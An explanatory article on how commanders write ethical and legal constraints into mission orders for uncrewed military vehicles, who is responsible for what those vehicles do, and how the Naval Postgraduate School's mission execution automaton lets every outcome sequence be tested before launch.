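# Ethical constraints in orders to autonomous military vehicles, and the responsibility of commanders

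## Commanders, uncrewed vehicles and the meaning of responsibility

An autonomous military vehicle has no crew aboard and carries out some or all of its mission without a person steering it. Its commander limits what it may do mainly through its orders. The ethical constraints in those orders are conditions that must hold while the vehicle operates, such as an area it may not enter, a time by which it must turn back, or a permission it needs before it fires. Commanders draw these conditions from the law of armed conflict (the international law on conduct in war, also called international humanitarian law), their government's directions on the use of force, and their own judgement. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how far a machine can keep to these conditions and whether the officer who wrote them is still responsible for what the vehicle does.

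Navies are adopting these craft quickly. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that a midsize uncrewed ship sailed with the USS *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group in October 2026, the first time a carrier strike group had deployed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on another ship. Hung Cao, the acting secretary of the US Navy, said the service had used underwater vehicles to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz. By December, Pentagon officials were working to deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier, according to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

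### A vehicle out of contact

Suppose the captain of an attack submarine sends a small underwater vehicle out through a torpedo tube to watch a strait. It will be away for four days, and for most of that time nobody will be able to reach it.

In 2025 the USS *Delaware* launched an uncrewed underwater vehicle called Yellow Moray from a torpedo tube in European waters and recovered it the same way, three times (Cole, 2025, *USS Delaware Completes First Yellow Moray UUV Operations*). Each trip lasted six to ten hours and followed a programme that the crew had loaded beforehand. In an earlier attempt in a Norwegian fjord, the vehicle failed several times to get back into the tube, and technicians later found damage to a critical part. The Royal Navy has also launched and recovered vehicles from a submarine in the Mediterranean (Royal Navy, 2025).

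The US Navy lists seabed mapping, mine detection and intelligence gathering among the uses of such vehicles. None of these needs a weapon, but armed versions are coming. On 13 September 2026 the British uncrewed submarine *Excalibur* launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland. Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) calls the launch a proof of concept. The trial dealt with fitting the torpedo to the craft mechanically, electrically and in software. It did not cover who would decide to fire the torpedo or under what orders.

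A submarine's crew cannot easily steer a submerged vehicle remotely, because seawater absorbs ordinary radio within metres and the vehicle has no satellite link. Sound travels much further, at roughly 1,500 metres a second, but it carries little data, and a captain who queries a vehicle 15 kilometres away waits at least twenty seconds for the reply. The vehicle could come up and raise an aerial, but an enemy might then see it, jam the frequency or trace the signal. The submarine has an even stronger reason to keep quiet, because its survival depends on nobody hearing it and every transmission reveals its direction to a listener.

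Distance alone is less of an obstacle than it sounds. In 2025 operators in Australia controlled *Excalibur* in British waters, some 10,000 miles away, according to TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel*, but those were home waters in peacetime. In Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, the US chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, doubts that what worked for uncrewed systems on land in Ukraine will carry over to 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. The article also raises the possibility that the enemy sinks the controlling ship, which could leave working vehicles with nobody to command them.

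### Remote operation, supervised autonomy and operation without contact

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. To determine a commander's responsibility, it is more useful to ask when a person can still step in than whether a vehicle is "autonomous".

In remote operation, a person steers the vehicle over a live link, as the operators in Australia did. In supervised autonomy, the vehicle picks its own moves while a person watches and can stop it, which requires a link good enough for a warning to reach the person and a veto to reach the vehicle in time. In operation without contact, nobody can watch or veto, and the vehicle works from what its commander and builders gave it before launch. A single trip may include all three. An operator might steer the vehicle clear of the submarine's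 hull, follow it by acoustic link for the first few kilometres, and then lose contact until the fourth day.

Official language tends to assume that humans remain in contact with the vehicle. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine states that humans currently initiate actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. For a vehicle four days out of contact, that can be true only if consent given before launch counts as being in the loop.

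A group at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), the US Navy's graduate university, has worked on this problem for many years. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) calls the group's underwater vehicles "semi-autonomous". The vehicle works alone in normal conditions. When it detects that a manoeuvre might breach a legal or moral limit, it either abandons the mission and goes home or refers the decision to its commander. In the paper's example, the vehicle is chasing an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine preserve legally closed to both of them. Referring the decision requires a communications link. Without one, the vehicle must surface and call, wait, or give up the chase.

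### The law, and the rules a government adds to it

The law of armed conflict applies to weapons with autonomous functions as it does to other weapons, and Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, treats this as generally acknowledged. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, group the main legal arguments about such weapons under three principles.

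- Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets: a torpedo may go to the enemy frigate, and not to the trawler fishing nearby.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm it is likely to cause would be excessive against the military advantage expected from it: a commander may have to leave a minelayer alone while a full ferry lies alongside.
- Precautions are the practicable steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians: checking a doubtful sonar contact a second time, or waiting until the merchant ships have passed.

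Brutzman and colleagues describe proportionality more loosely. They present it mainly as economy of force, the duty to use no more force than the objective requires, though they add that the damage must be reasonable given the importance of the objective. An attack can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, one small torpedo may be the least force that will sink the minelayer but may still kill far too many people on the ferry.

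The same paper says that engineers can "straightforwardly" program a vehicle never to target civilians, but it sets aside the general problem of recognising who is a civilian, which is most of the difficulty. The group starts under water because civilians are few there, charts show most seabed structures, and trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate. This reasoning is persuasive for a vehicle that maps the seabed, but much less so for one with a torpedo in a busy strait, because the torpedo can reach surface traffic.

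Rules of engagement are a state's or coalition's directions on when and how its forces may use force. Davis, Brutzman and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles*, describe them as the form in which forces often receive the law. They usually contain policy too. For example, the law might allow a submarine to attack an enemy warship on sight, but a government that wants to avoid a wider war might order its captains to fire only if fired upon. Rules of engagement can therefore be stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School project summary, adds commanders' moral guidance to the law and rules of engagement that vehicles must observe, even over long durations and distances.

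Duration matters here because the rules can change while a vehicle is out of contact. A government can revise its rules of engagement overnight, or a ceasefire can begin, but a vehicle on its third day out of contact is still following the rules its commander gave it on the first day.

### What "responsible" can mean

One accident at sea, with no weapon involved, shows how many things people mean by "responsibility". On 5 October 2024 HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy ship with 75 people aboard, ran onto a reef off Samoa while surveying it, and it sank the next day. The chief of navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, explained in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) that the crew had left the autopilot on without realising it, and decided that the thruster controls had broken when the ship failed to turn.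 The ship hit the reef at 11 knots and travelled another 365 metres. According to the NZ Herald, the crew took ten minutes to regain full control of propulsion, which they did by switching the autopilot off.

The autopilot was a cause of the loss because it held the ship on a heading toward land. The crew's mistakes were also causes. Causal responsibility means only being a cause, so a machine, a storm or a worn bearing can have it.

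Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a post, and it exists before anything goes wrong. According to the NZ Herald, Golding said investigators were looking at the person steering, the officer overseeing that person and the officer overseeing the ship, although only the first had a hand on the controls.

Moral responsibility, the kind that makes blame fair, depends on what people knew, should have known and could have done. The crew of HMNZS Manawanui sincerely misread the fault, but that does not clear them, because standard procedure called for a check that the ship was under manual control, and nobody made it. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) found twelve further factors besides the direct causes, and *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* (Schuler, 2025)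 points to gaps in training. Some of the blame may therefore belong to people who were not in Samoa that day.

A court asks the narrower question of whether a person's conduct fits the words of an offence. Three officers faced a court martial over the sinking of HMNZS Manawanui. The Otago Daily Times' *Charges laid over sinking of HMNZS Manawanui* lists one charge of negligently *causing* a ship to be lost and two of negligently *permitting* it, one of which has an alternative charge of failing to perform a duty. The captain denied the charges against her, her barrister said in Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial over Manawanui*. The distinction matters for uncrewed vehicles because a commander whose vehicle does harm while out of contact will usually look more like someone who permitted the harm than someone who caused it.

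Accountability is the duty to explain one's actions to someone entitled to an explanation. Daily Cargo News noted that the court of inquiry had no disciplinary role, but Golding still published its report as fully as he could because, he said, the navy owed the public transparency about the causes. The navy gave this account before any court had convicted anyone. Liability concerns punishment or payment. Samoa News' *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking* lists a maximum of two years in prison for negligently causing the loss, with lesser punishments including dismissal and loss of rank. The ship also spilled hundreds of thousands of litres of diesel and oil, and a state can owe money for such damage even when none of its officers has committed a crime.

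People were within reach of the *Manawanui*'s controls throughout but did not have control of the ship, which is evidence against assuming that human presence ensures control. The case cannot settle who is responsible for a machine's choices, because an autopilot that holds a heading is far simpler than a vehicle that plans its own search.

### The order and the act

Micro-level control is control over what one vehicle does at one moment, such as a turn, a sonar pulse or a shot. Macro-level accountability means answering for a whole mission, including its purpose, plan, authorisation and combined effects. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons has stayed at the micro level. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, objects that discussions of human control usually cover only the weapon and its operator while the weapon is in use.

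Senior officers have rarely had direct control over weapons. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* defines operational command as turning broad objectives into concrete tasks for the forces that will carry them out. An operational commander authorises a mission and answers for how the assigned forces are used, but does not aim the weapons. *Command Responsibility* (2021) starts from the premise that commanders do not directly control each engagement and that their responsibility rests on their broader control of operations.

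Admirals have long sent submarines to sea under written orders and then heard nothing from them for weeks. The admiral answers for the orders, and the captain answers for what the submarine does under them. An uncrewed vehicle has no captain aboard, which raises the question of whether a commander who controls the order, but not each act, can answer for the result. If nobody can, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Foresight is one plausible link between order and result. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) interprets the law as requiring commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of the weapons they use, and treats a machine's records as evidence for holding a commander to account, never as an excuse.

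The Naval Postgraduate School group proposes to write ethical constraints into the order and leave moral judgement to people. A commander writes the mission as a series of steps with limits attached, in a form that officers can read and vehicles can execute, and approves it after testing. The vehicle must detect when it is about to cross a limit and do what the order prescribes, which requires neither a conscience nor human-like intelligence. McGhee, quoted by Davis, Brutzman and colleagues, held in 2016 that such constraints were already possible without further advances in artificial intelligence. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) argues that responsibility for a correct and ethical mission can then rest with a single, legally culpable person, and that people can supervise vehicles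 in this way "without constant communications". The group's web page, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, asserts that the law of armed conflict does not permit anyone to release uncontrolled robots with lethal potential at sea, and that officers must keep supervisory control even if they lose communications. The proposal meets this demanding legal standard only if a well-made order is itself a form of control.

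## Writing a mission order as goals, constraints and outcomes

The Naval Postgraduate School group developed its method on one small mission, which it reused for years. In this mission, which involves no weapon, an underwater vehicle searches two areas, samples the environment, meets another vehicle and returns. In *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012) wrote the mission as an order that a submarine's crew could follow, then converted it for a vehicle with no crew.

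### From a list of tasks to five goals

The simplest form of the order is a list of five tasks: search Area A, take a sample there, search Area B, meet the second vehicle in Area C, and go to the recovery position. A human crew could work from that list because, if they found nothing in Area A, the captain could ask headquarters what to do next or use his own judgement. A vehicle out of contact cannot ask, and the group does not want it to improvise, so someone has to decide before launch what happens when a task goes wrong.

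The group therefore rewrites each task as a goal, with one next step for success and another for failure.

| Goal | Next step after success | Next step after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission abort |

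A mission can now end well even if the vehicle fails at some goals and never attempts others. Writing the branches also exposes questions that are easy to miss in a plain list. When Brutzman and colleagues reviewed their own order in 2012, they could not justify one branch, which sent the vehicle home if it failed to get a sample in Area A. They asked why it should not go on to try in Area B and, if the sample was the purpose of the mission, why it should not go home after getting one. They concluded that only a higher authority could say whether the order contained a mistake. Davis and colleagues still had the same branch in their 2016 version. A submarine's crew would probably have settled the matter during the mission, and the person who wrote the order might never have heard about it.

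### Limits that hold while the vehicle works

A vehicle could achieve every goal and still behave dangerously, for example by crossing a shipping lane just below the surface on its way to Area A. Davis and colleagues therefore attach constraints to ordinary goals. They see no need for a special "ethical" kind of mission, since human crews also carry out ordinary tasks within limits. Their example has six main constraints. In the table, a surface contact is anything the vehicle's sensors detect on the surface, usually a ship or boat.

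| Constraint | Goals covered |
|---|---|
| 1. Navigation stays accurate within acceptable limits | All |
| 2. All safety equipment works | All |
| 3. All mission systems work | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4. The vehicle keeps 1,000 m to the side of shipping lanes, or stays at least 20 m deep | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 5. The vehicle can detect surface contacts within 5,000 m | All |
| 6. The vehicle stays at least 1,000 m from any surface contact it detects | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

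Only Constraints 4 and 6 protect other people directly. The rest mostly concern whether the vehicle is able to comply with those two. For example, if it has lost track of its position, it cannot work out how far away the shipping lane is.

Constraint 6 presumably leaves out Goal 5 because a ship has to come close to pick the vehicle up. Davis and colleagues add a seventh constraint for that last leg, a minimum depth of 20 metres. It needs careful wording because, taken literally, it forbids the vehicle from surfacing for recovery until Goal 5 has ended.

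The distances also need checking. A ship heading straight for the vehicle at 20 knots from 5,000 metres away arrives in about eight minutes. A vehicle making 3 knots can move only about 750 metres aside in that time, so the ship will pass within 1,000 metres whatever the vehicle does. Diving does not help, because Constraint 6, unlike Constraint 4, does not allow depth as an alternative to distance. Someone else can therefore cause the vehicle to break its orders. To set a limit that the vehicle can always keep, a commander would have to require a longer detection range, allow a smaller stand-off, or let depth count.

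### A third way for a goal to end

In 2013, Brutzman and colleagues counted a goal as failed when the vehicle was about to break a constraint, but suggested a separate result as a possible improvement. By 2016, the design included this result. A goal now ends in success, failure, or a constraint outcome, which means that the vehicle stops because continuing would break a constraint.

The difference matters when the two outcomes call for different next steps. Suppose the vehicle searches the whole of Area A and finds nothing. The goal has failed, and the vehicle goes on to Area B, where the object may be. Now suppose its search camera breaks halfway through Area A. Constraint 3 requires working mission systems for Goals 1, 2 and 3, so the vehicle may not search Area B either. It may still meet the second vehicle, because Constraint 3 does not cover Goal 4. The 2012 order already provided for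 this by sending the vehicle straight to Goal 4 if it could not search Area A ethically. An order that treated the broken camera as an ordinary failure would needlessly send the vehicle to Area B.

Even on this scale, the difference between an ethical failure and an ordinary one is easy to miss. Brutzman and colleagues reprinted that rule in 2013 next to a test run in which a person reports that the vehicle cannot search Area A ethically. The program should have gone to Goal 4 under the rule, but it went to Area B, as it would have after an ordinary failure.

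Each goal has only one branch for the constraint outcome, however many constraints apply to it. If a trawler comes too close in Area A, Constraint 6 ends the search and the vehicle leaves for the rendezvous, just as it would if its camera broke, even though Area B may be empty of ships. In the 2017 position paper by Brutzman and colleagues, the same outcome can also mean that the goal has run out of time or that the vehicle cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Elsewhere the group treats running out of time as failure, so a commander would need to know which convention a given vehicle follows. The group's formal vocabulary allows more kinds of outcome, so an order could handle the trawler and the broken camera differently, but someone would then have to write and test more branches.

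Constraints that cover the whole mission raise a harder problem, because they apply even on the way home. Constraint 5 is one of these. If the vehicle loses the ability to detect ships while it is in Area A, the search ends, then the rendezvous and the journey home end for the same reason, and the mission aborts. The group's test runs include this sequence of three constraint outcomes followed by an abort. The commander may want this, since a vehicle that cannot detect ships is a danger to them. But if it stops in the middle of a strait, it is still a danger, and an enemy might find it.

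"Abort" also has no definite meaning until someone decides what the vehicle will physically do. In Brutzman and McGhee's 2019 mission diagram for a craft searching for a sailor overboard, the craft halts after an unexpected problem and awaits further orders. That suits a surface craft with a working radio, but an underwater vehicle that halts may sink, drift or float up into view, and its commander has to choose among these before launch.

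### Three levels of control, modelled on a submarine's crew

The vehicle's software has to turn "search Area A" into rudder movements. For this, the group uses a 1993 design called the Rational Behavior Model, which divides the work the way a submarine's crew does.

The strategic level chooses the next goal, as the commanding officer would. The tactical level does the job of the officers on watch, carrying out the goal by planning the search, avoiding obstacles and ordering changes of course and depth. The execution level works the diving planes, rudder and engines, as junior sailors would, and has to respond to the sea in real time.

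For Goal 1, the strategic level sends the tactical level the command to search Area A, then pauses. The tactical level works out a track and sends courses, depths and sensor settings to the execution level. It uses the sensor readings it gets back to maintain a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which it checks against the constraints. When the goal ends, the tactical level reports success, failure or a constraint outcome, and the strategic level looks up the next goal. The group calls the complete set of goals and rules for moving between them a mission execution automaton.

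The strategic level does no arithmetic and does not represent continuous time or space. It receives the report that Goal 1 ended in a constraint outcome, but not that a trawler was 1,050 metres away on the port side. This makes the top level simple enough for people to read and test thoroughly, but it also makes the comparison with a commanding officer rather weak. A captain who hears that a trawler is near can ask the sonar operator how sure he is, or raise the periscope and look. The strategic level cannot check the tactical level's report, so if the tactical level has calculated the range wrongly, the strategic level will follow the wrong branch even though the order contains no fault.

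The group tested the three-level design in Monterey Bay with a small vehicle called Phoenix and a larger one called Aries. Aries carried out missions with branches for success and failure. The group had not yet thought of the constraint outcome when it built and ran Aries, and it first tested that part of the method in simulation. The sea trials are therefore good evidence that a vehicle can follow a branching order, but they did not test whether it can recognise in open water when it is about to break a constraint.

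### A search goal in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language

To give officers and vehicles a common way of writing mission orders, the group uses the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured text format that Davis set out in his doctoral dissertation. Its simpler commands resemble an officer's orders on a ship's bridge, such as to steer a course or go to a certain depth. Above these it has twelve kinds of goal, which range from searching and patrolling to jamming, demolition and attack. According to Davis and colleagues, in 2016 the group's simulator could fully test only the search, patrol and reposition goals. It did not yet support the rendezvous in the example mission, so the simulated vehicle recorded Goal 4 as a failure and went home, as the order required.

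The group's AVCL version of Goal 1 gives the vehicle these instructions:

- Search an area for more than one target, with a detection probability of 0.8.
- Stay within a rectangle 500 metres wide and 3,000 metres long, whose north-west corner lies at 36.69 degrees north and 121.90 degrees west.
- Stay between 25 and 75 metres deep.

A commander who sets the detection probability at 0.8 accepts that a properly conducted search will miss one object in five. The order leaves the method to the tactical level. If the area has no obstacles, the vehicle might go up and down in parallel lines. If there are hazards and no reliable chart, it might feel its way forward, back out of dead ends and mark them as closed.

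The order should also define what counts as success. In one of the group's examples, a search succeeds when the vehicle finds the object and fails when it has covered the area without finding it. This definition is harder to apply to a search for several objects, because finding two does not show whether there is a third.

The order gives depth limits of 25 and 75 metres, but the group's plain-English explanation gives 25 and 50. The explanation also rounds the latitude to 36.7 degrees, which moves the corner of the search area about 1.1 kilometres north, more than a third of the area's length. These mistakes are harmless in a worked example, but at sea, an officer who approved the English version would expect the vehicle to stay above 50 metres and might send a friendly submarine through at 60.

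### Three requirements for accepting responsibility

The group holds that an operator can take responsibility for a vehicle's conduct only if he can foresee it. It sets three requirements for this.

- Semantic correctness: the operator gives a rigorous definition of the mission that he himself fully understands, and can assure himself that the vehicle will move from one goal to the next as he intends under all foreseeable circumstances.
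- Consistent clarity: the vehicle carries out the same description that the operator approved, and nothing can change its meaning between approval and execution.
- Executable composition: the order contains only behaviours that people have good reason to trust this particular vehicle to perform. The vehicle must also recognise when it cannot complete a goal and when it is about to break a constraint.

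The two versions of the depth limit show what consistent clarity is meant to prevent. This requirement is demanding, and the group's earlier procedure did not obviously meet it. In 2012 Brutzman and colleagues proposed that a senior mission specialist approve the order in a form that people can test, and that a series of other specialists then turn it into code for the vehicle. One named person would answer for the code at each stage. That makes it easier to trace who introduced an error, but the operator has still approved a different text from the one the vehicle runs. AVCL reduces the problem for vehicles that can read it. For other vehicles, someone has to translate the AVCL into the vehicle's own commands, and the operator has to trust the translator as well as the order.

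Executable composition depends on the people who built and tested the vehicle. An officer can understand the order "search Area A", but he usually cannot inspect the software that carries it out. The group accepts this and suggests that if his trust in the vehicle's abilities proves misplaced, the manufacturer or programmer is responsible for the flawed design. In *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2018) therefore call for thorough simulation, testing and certification of the vehicle's responses before people direct it remotely. The operator's responsibility for the order thus depends on the quality of work that other people did earlier, perhaps years before he joined the ship.

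The group's method meets the requirement of semantic correctness better than it meets the others, because an order with five goals and three outcomes for each is short enough to read in full. But semantic correctness concerns only the sequence of goals. An operator can know exactly which goal follows a constraint outcome in Area A without knowing what the vehicle will encounter there.

### Turning a legal standard into a true-or-false test

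A constraint works only if a person or system can check it. Brutzman and colleagues require that a supervising person, a simulation or the vehicle's own sensors be able to evaluate every constraint as true or false. Several constraints may apply to one goal, but their combined result must still be a single true or false.

A no-go zone meets this requirement easily. The commander draws a boundary, and the vehicle compares its position with it. Time limits, depth bands and clearance to enter an area work similarly, and by 2016 Davis and colleagues could write all of these in AVCL and test them in simulation. But the check is only as accurate as the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which tends to drift under water, where GPS does not reach. Davis and colleagues noted that their simulator still needed models of sensor error. If the estimate may be off by 300 metres, a careful commander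 extends the zone's boundary outward by 300 metres.

Distinguishing between military and civilian targets is harder. A commander can write "attack only contacts classified as hostile", and software can instantly check whether a contact has that label. The difficult part is deciding whether a blurred sonar contact is a frigate or a trawler, and the constraint assumes that this decision has already been made. In 2016 AVCL could not express the identification of a contact or the judgement that it had hostile intent, though Davis and colleagues pointed out that existing command systems already held such data.

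Proportionality cannot be written as a constraint under Brutzman and colleagues' own requirement, because they describe the considerations behind it as "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable". Davis and colleagues list a proportional weapons response among the things that AVCL could not yet express, and note that it would require models of weapons and threats. Better models would help, since they might predict how far the blast from a torpedo reaches or what an enemy ship could do if it survived. They would not settle the legal question of how much civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage of sinking the ship.

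A commander can put something measurable in its place. In the example of the minelayer with a ferry nearby, the order could forbid the vehicle to fire if any other vessel is within 500 metres of the target. The vehicle can check this, at least when its sensors work. But the rule applies equally to a ferry with 400 people aboard and an empty barge, and whether the minelayer is about to close a vital harbour or is going home with no mines left. It will prevent some lawful attacks, and it may allow an unlawful one if the ferry is 600 metres away and the torpedo is liable to run on and hit it.

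The 500-metre rule leaves out the weighing of harm against advantage on the facts of the particular attack. Whoever chose the distance did a version of that weighing days earlier, for a typical case, but the number does not record the reasons. A court that read the vehicle's log afterwards would learn that the target met the rule, but not whether anyone had considered the ferry.

The commander benefits from putting a number in the order, because other officers can read it, object to it, test it and find out who signed the order. The commander can also choose a limit well inside the law, such as a ban on all attacks within five kilometres of a ferry route, which lowers the risk of an unlawful attack without requiring the vehicle to weigh anything. True-or-false tests are much better suited to forbidding attacks than to authorising them, because a vehicle that passes every test has obeyed its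 order, but its attack may still be unlawful.

This limits one of the group's larger ambitions. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* sets the long-term objective of showing that no technological limitation prevents people from applying to robots the same kind of ethical constraints that already apply to humans. Human commanders already have to judge proportionality. The group can give a vehicle a stricter requirement instead, but it has not shown how a vehicle could judge proportionality itself.

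Davis and colleagues oppose letting the vehicle reason from the principle, as a captain does. They argue that outcomes become unpredictable when robots reason from general principles, and they call this danger the "HAL effect", after the disobedient computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They do accept artificial intelligence within a single tactical behaviour, such as a search, because the order still provides for success, failure and a constraint outcome. Their objection at the top level is mainly about predictability, so better answers alone would not meet it. A critic might reply that captains are unpredictable in the same way and that navies accept this. The group's best response is that a captain, unlike a vehicle, can answer for his decision afterwards.

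For cases that no test can settle, such as the chase into the marine preserve, the group would have the vehicle give up or send the decision back to a person. This is sensible, but the vehicle must first detect that the case is unclear. An order can help by telling the vehicle to treat any condition it cannot confirm it is meeting as one it is about to break. If the vehicle estimates that a ship is 1,100 metres away, give or take 200, it stops, because the ship may already be inside the 1,000-metre limit. Under this rule the vehicle will often return with its work unfinished, but a commander who leaves the rule out will have to accept some breaches. Such a rule does not help when the vehicle's software is wrong but reports high confidence. If the software has identified the ferry as the minelayer in this way, the target passes the test for hostile contacts and the vehicle does not refer the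 decision to a person.

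## Testing every path through a mission before launch

An officer who approves a mission order needs to know every sequence of goals the order can produce. The Naval Postgraduate School group therefore wants people to rehearse all of these sequences before launch. In 2012, Brutzman and colleagues called such testing a "moral imperative" for underwater vehicles in high-risk environments. Testing every sequence is feasible because an order has only a few goals, and each can end in only a few ways.

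### The mission execution automaton

The group defines a mission execution automaton as a mathematical object with eight parts:

M = (Q, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, b, δ, γ, q₀, F)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the search-and-sample mission |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The finite set of states | Goals 1 to 5, "mission complete" and "mission abort" |
| q₀ | The state in which the mission starts | Goal 1 |
| F | The final states, in which the mission is over | "Mission complete" and "mission abort" |
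| Γᵢ | The calls that the strategic level can send to the tactical level | "Search Area A", "Return to base" and so on |
| b | A blank call, which starts nothing | The call in both final states |
| γ | The function that gives each state its call | Goal 1 gives "Search Area A" |
| Γᵣ | The responses that the tactical level can return | Success, failure, constraint outcome |
| δ | The transition function, which takes a state and a response and gives the next state | Goal 1 and failure give Goal 3 |

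The automaton starts in Goal 1. The function γ supplies the call, the tactical level carries it out and returns a response, and δ gives the next state. This repeats until the mission reaches a final state. With five goals and three responses, δ has 15 entries, and an officer who has read them all knows every choice the strategic level can make.

To include limits, the group adds a set of constraints, C, and a function, τ, that specifies which of them apply to each state. In the example mission, τ gives Goal 1 all six constraints and Goal 4 all except the one about working mission systems.

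The automaton's next goal depends only on its current goal and the latest response, so a vehicle that reaches the rendezvous behaves the same way whether or not it has a sample aboard. Brutzman and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that a given sequence of outcomes always produces the same sequence of goals, and they based the operator's accountability on this predictability.

The group presents the automaton as a generalisation of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which consists of a finite set of states and an unlimited tape for reading and writing. The group replaces the tape with a person or a robot. This shows that the design is very general, but generality does not help with testing, because nobody can test everything a Turing machine might do. An order can be tested because it consists only of the finite set of states.

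### A person plays the vehicle

The group wrote its first versions in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a way to satisfy a query. The program that can run any mission is 14 lines long, and the order for the example mission is 28 lines.

McGhee, Brutzman and Davis (2011), in *A Universal Multiphase Mission Execution Automaton (MEA) with Prolog Implementation*, tested a version with two outcomes, success and failure, by having a person play the vehicle. The program displays a command and a question, and the person types "y" or "n". One of their published runs went like this:

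| Command | What the program asked | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search Area A | Whether the search had succeeded | Yes |
| Take a sample | Whether the vehicle had got one | No |
| Go back to base | Whether it had arrived | Yes |

The program then displayed "Mission succeeded", although the vehicle had brought back no sample. Under the order, the mission is complete once the vehicle reaches the recovery position, so the message is not a programming error. An officer who sees it in a rehearsal can decide whether reaching that position is what he means by success. If he first sees the message in a report from a real mission, it could mislead him.

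After each run, the program also printed "Yes". McGhee and colleagues treat running a mission as proving a theorem, and they say an order is proved "true" when it returns "yes", whether the mission completes or aborts. This proves only that the program reached a final state. People still have to judge whether the sequence was the one they wanted. In 2012, Brutzman and colleagues reserved the phrase "proved correct" for an order after people have reviewed every sequence and all their questions have been resolved.

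The strategic level receives the same response whether a person types it or a vehicle sends it, so the group can replace the person in stages, first with a mixture of human and robot decisions and then with simulated software alone. The rehearsal is limited when a person types "y", because that person supplies a judgement that a real vehicle would have to make from its sensors. When Brutzman and colleagues added constraints to the program in 2012, it displayed the question "Ethical execution possible?" and a person answered. They accepted that software could not yet be expected to make such judgements as well as a person. The rehearsal does not test the tactical level, which in the group's design is the first to detect that a constraint is at risk.

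### Counting the sequences

To find out how many runs a full test needs, one can count backwards from the end of the mission. Each final state counts as one sequence. For any other state, the number of sequences is the sum of the numbers for the states that can follow it:

N(q) = sum of N(δ(q, r)) over all responses r

With two outcomes for each goal, the example mission gives these totals:

| Starting from | Calculation | Outcome sequences |
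|---|---|---|
| Goal 5 | Success or failure ends the mission: 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Goal 4 | Both outcomes lead to Goal 5: 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Goal 3 | Both outcomes lead to Goal 4: 4 + 4 | 8 |
| Goal 2 | Success leads to Goal 3, failure to Goal 5: 8 + 2 | 10 |
| Goal 1 | Success leads to Goal 2, failure to Goal 3: 10 + 8 | 18 |

A tester therefore needs 18 runs to cover every outcome sequence. Some of these runs follow the same route, because Goals 3 and 4 each lead to the same next step whether they succeed or fail. In 2012, Brutzman and colleagues left out the questions for those two goals, which reduced the test to six runs.

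A third outcome quickly raises the number of sequences. In the group's published runs, a constraint outcome in Area A sends the vehicle to the rendezvous, one at the rendezvous sends it towards home, and one on the journey home leads to an abort. If constraint outcomes at Goals 2 and 3 also sent the vehicle home, there would be 57 sequences.

The 2012 test with constraints used a simpler arrangement of eight yes-or-no questions. These allow 256 combinations of answers, but most runs end before all eight questions come up. To find the possible runs, Brutzman and colleagues answered "no" to each question unless that would repeat an earlier run, in which case they answered "yes". They found 19 runs, examined them all, and agreed that the program applied the constraints correctly.

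But the order they printed allows only 18 sequences (the match with the earlier total is a coincidence). Under that order, a vehicle that cannot search Area A ethically goes to Goal 4, from which four sequences are possible. In the faulty test run described earlier, it went to Goal 3, from which five are possible, which accounts for the nineteenth sequence. Either the three authors reviewed five runs that broke their own rule and did not notice, or they tested a different program from the one they printed. Exhaustive testing shows people every case, but they still have to spot the wrong ones and test the version that the vehicle will run.

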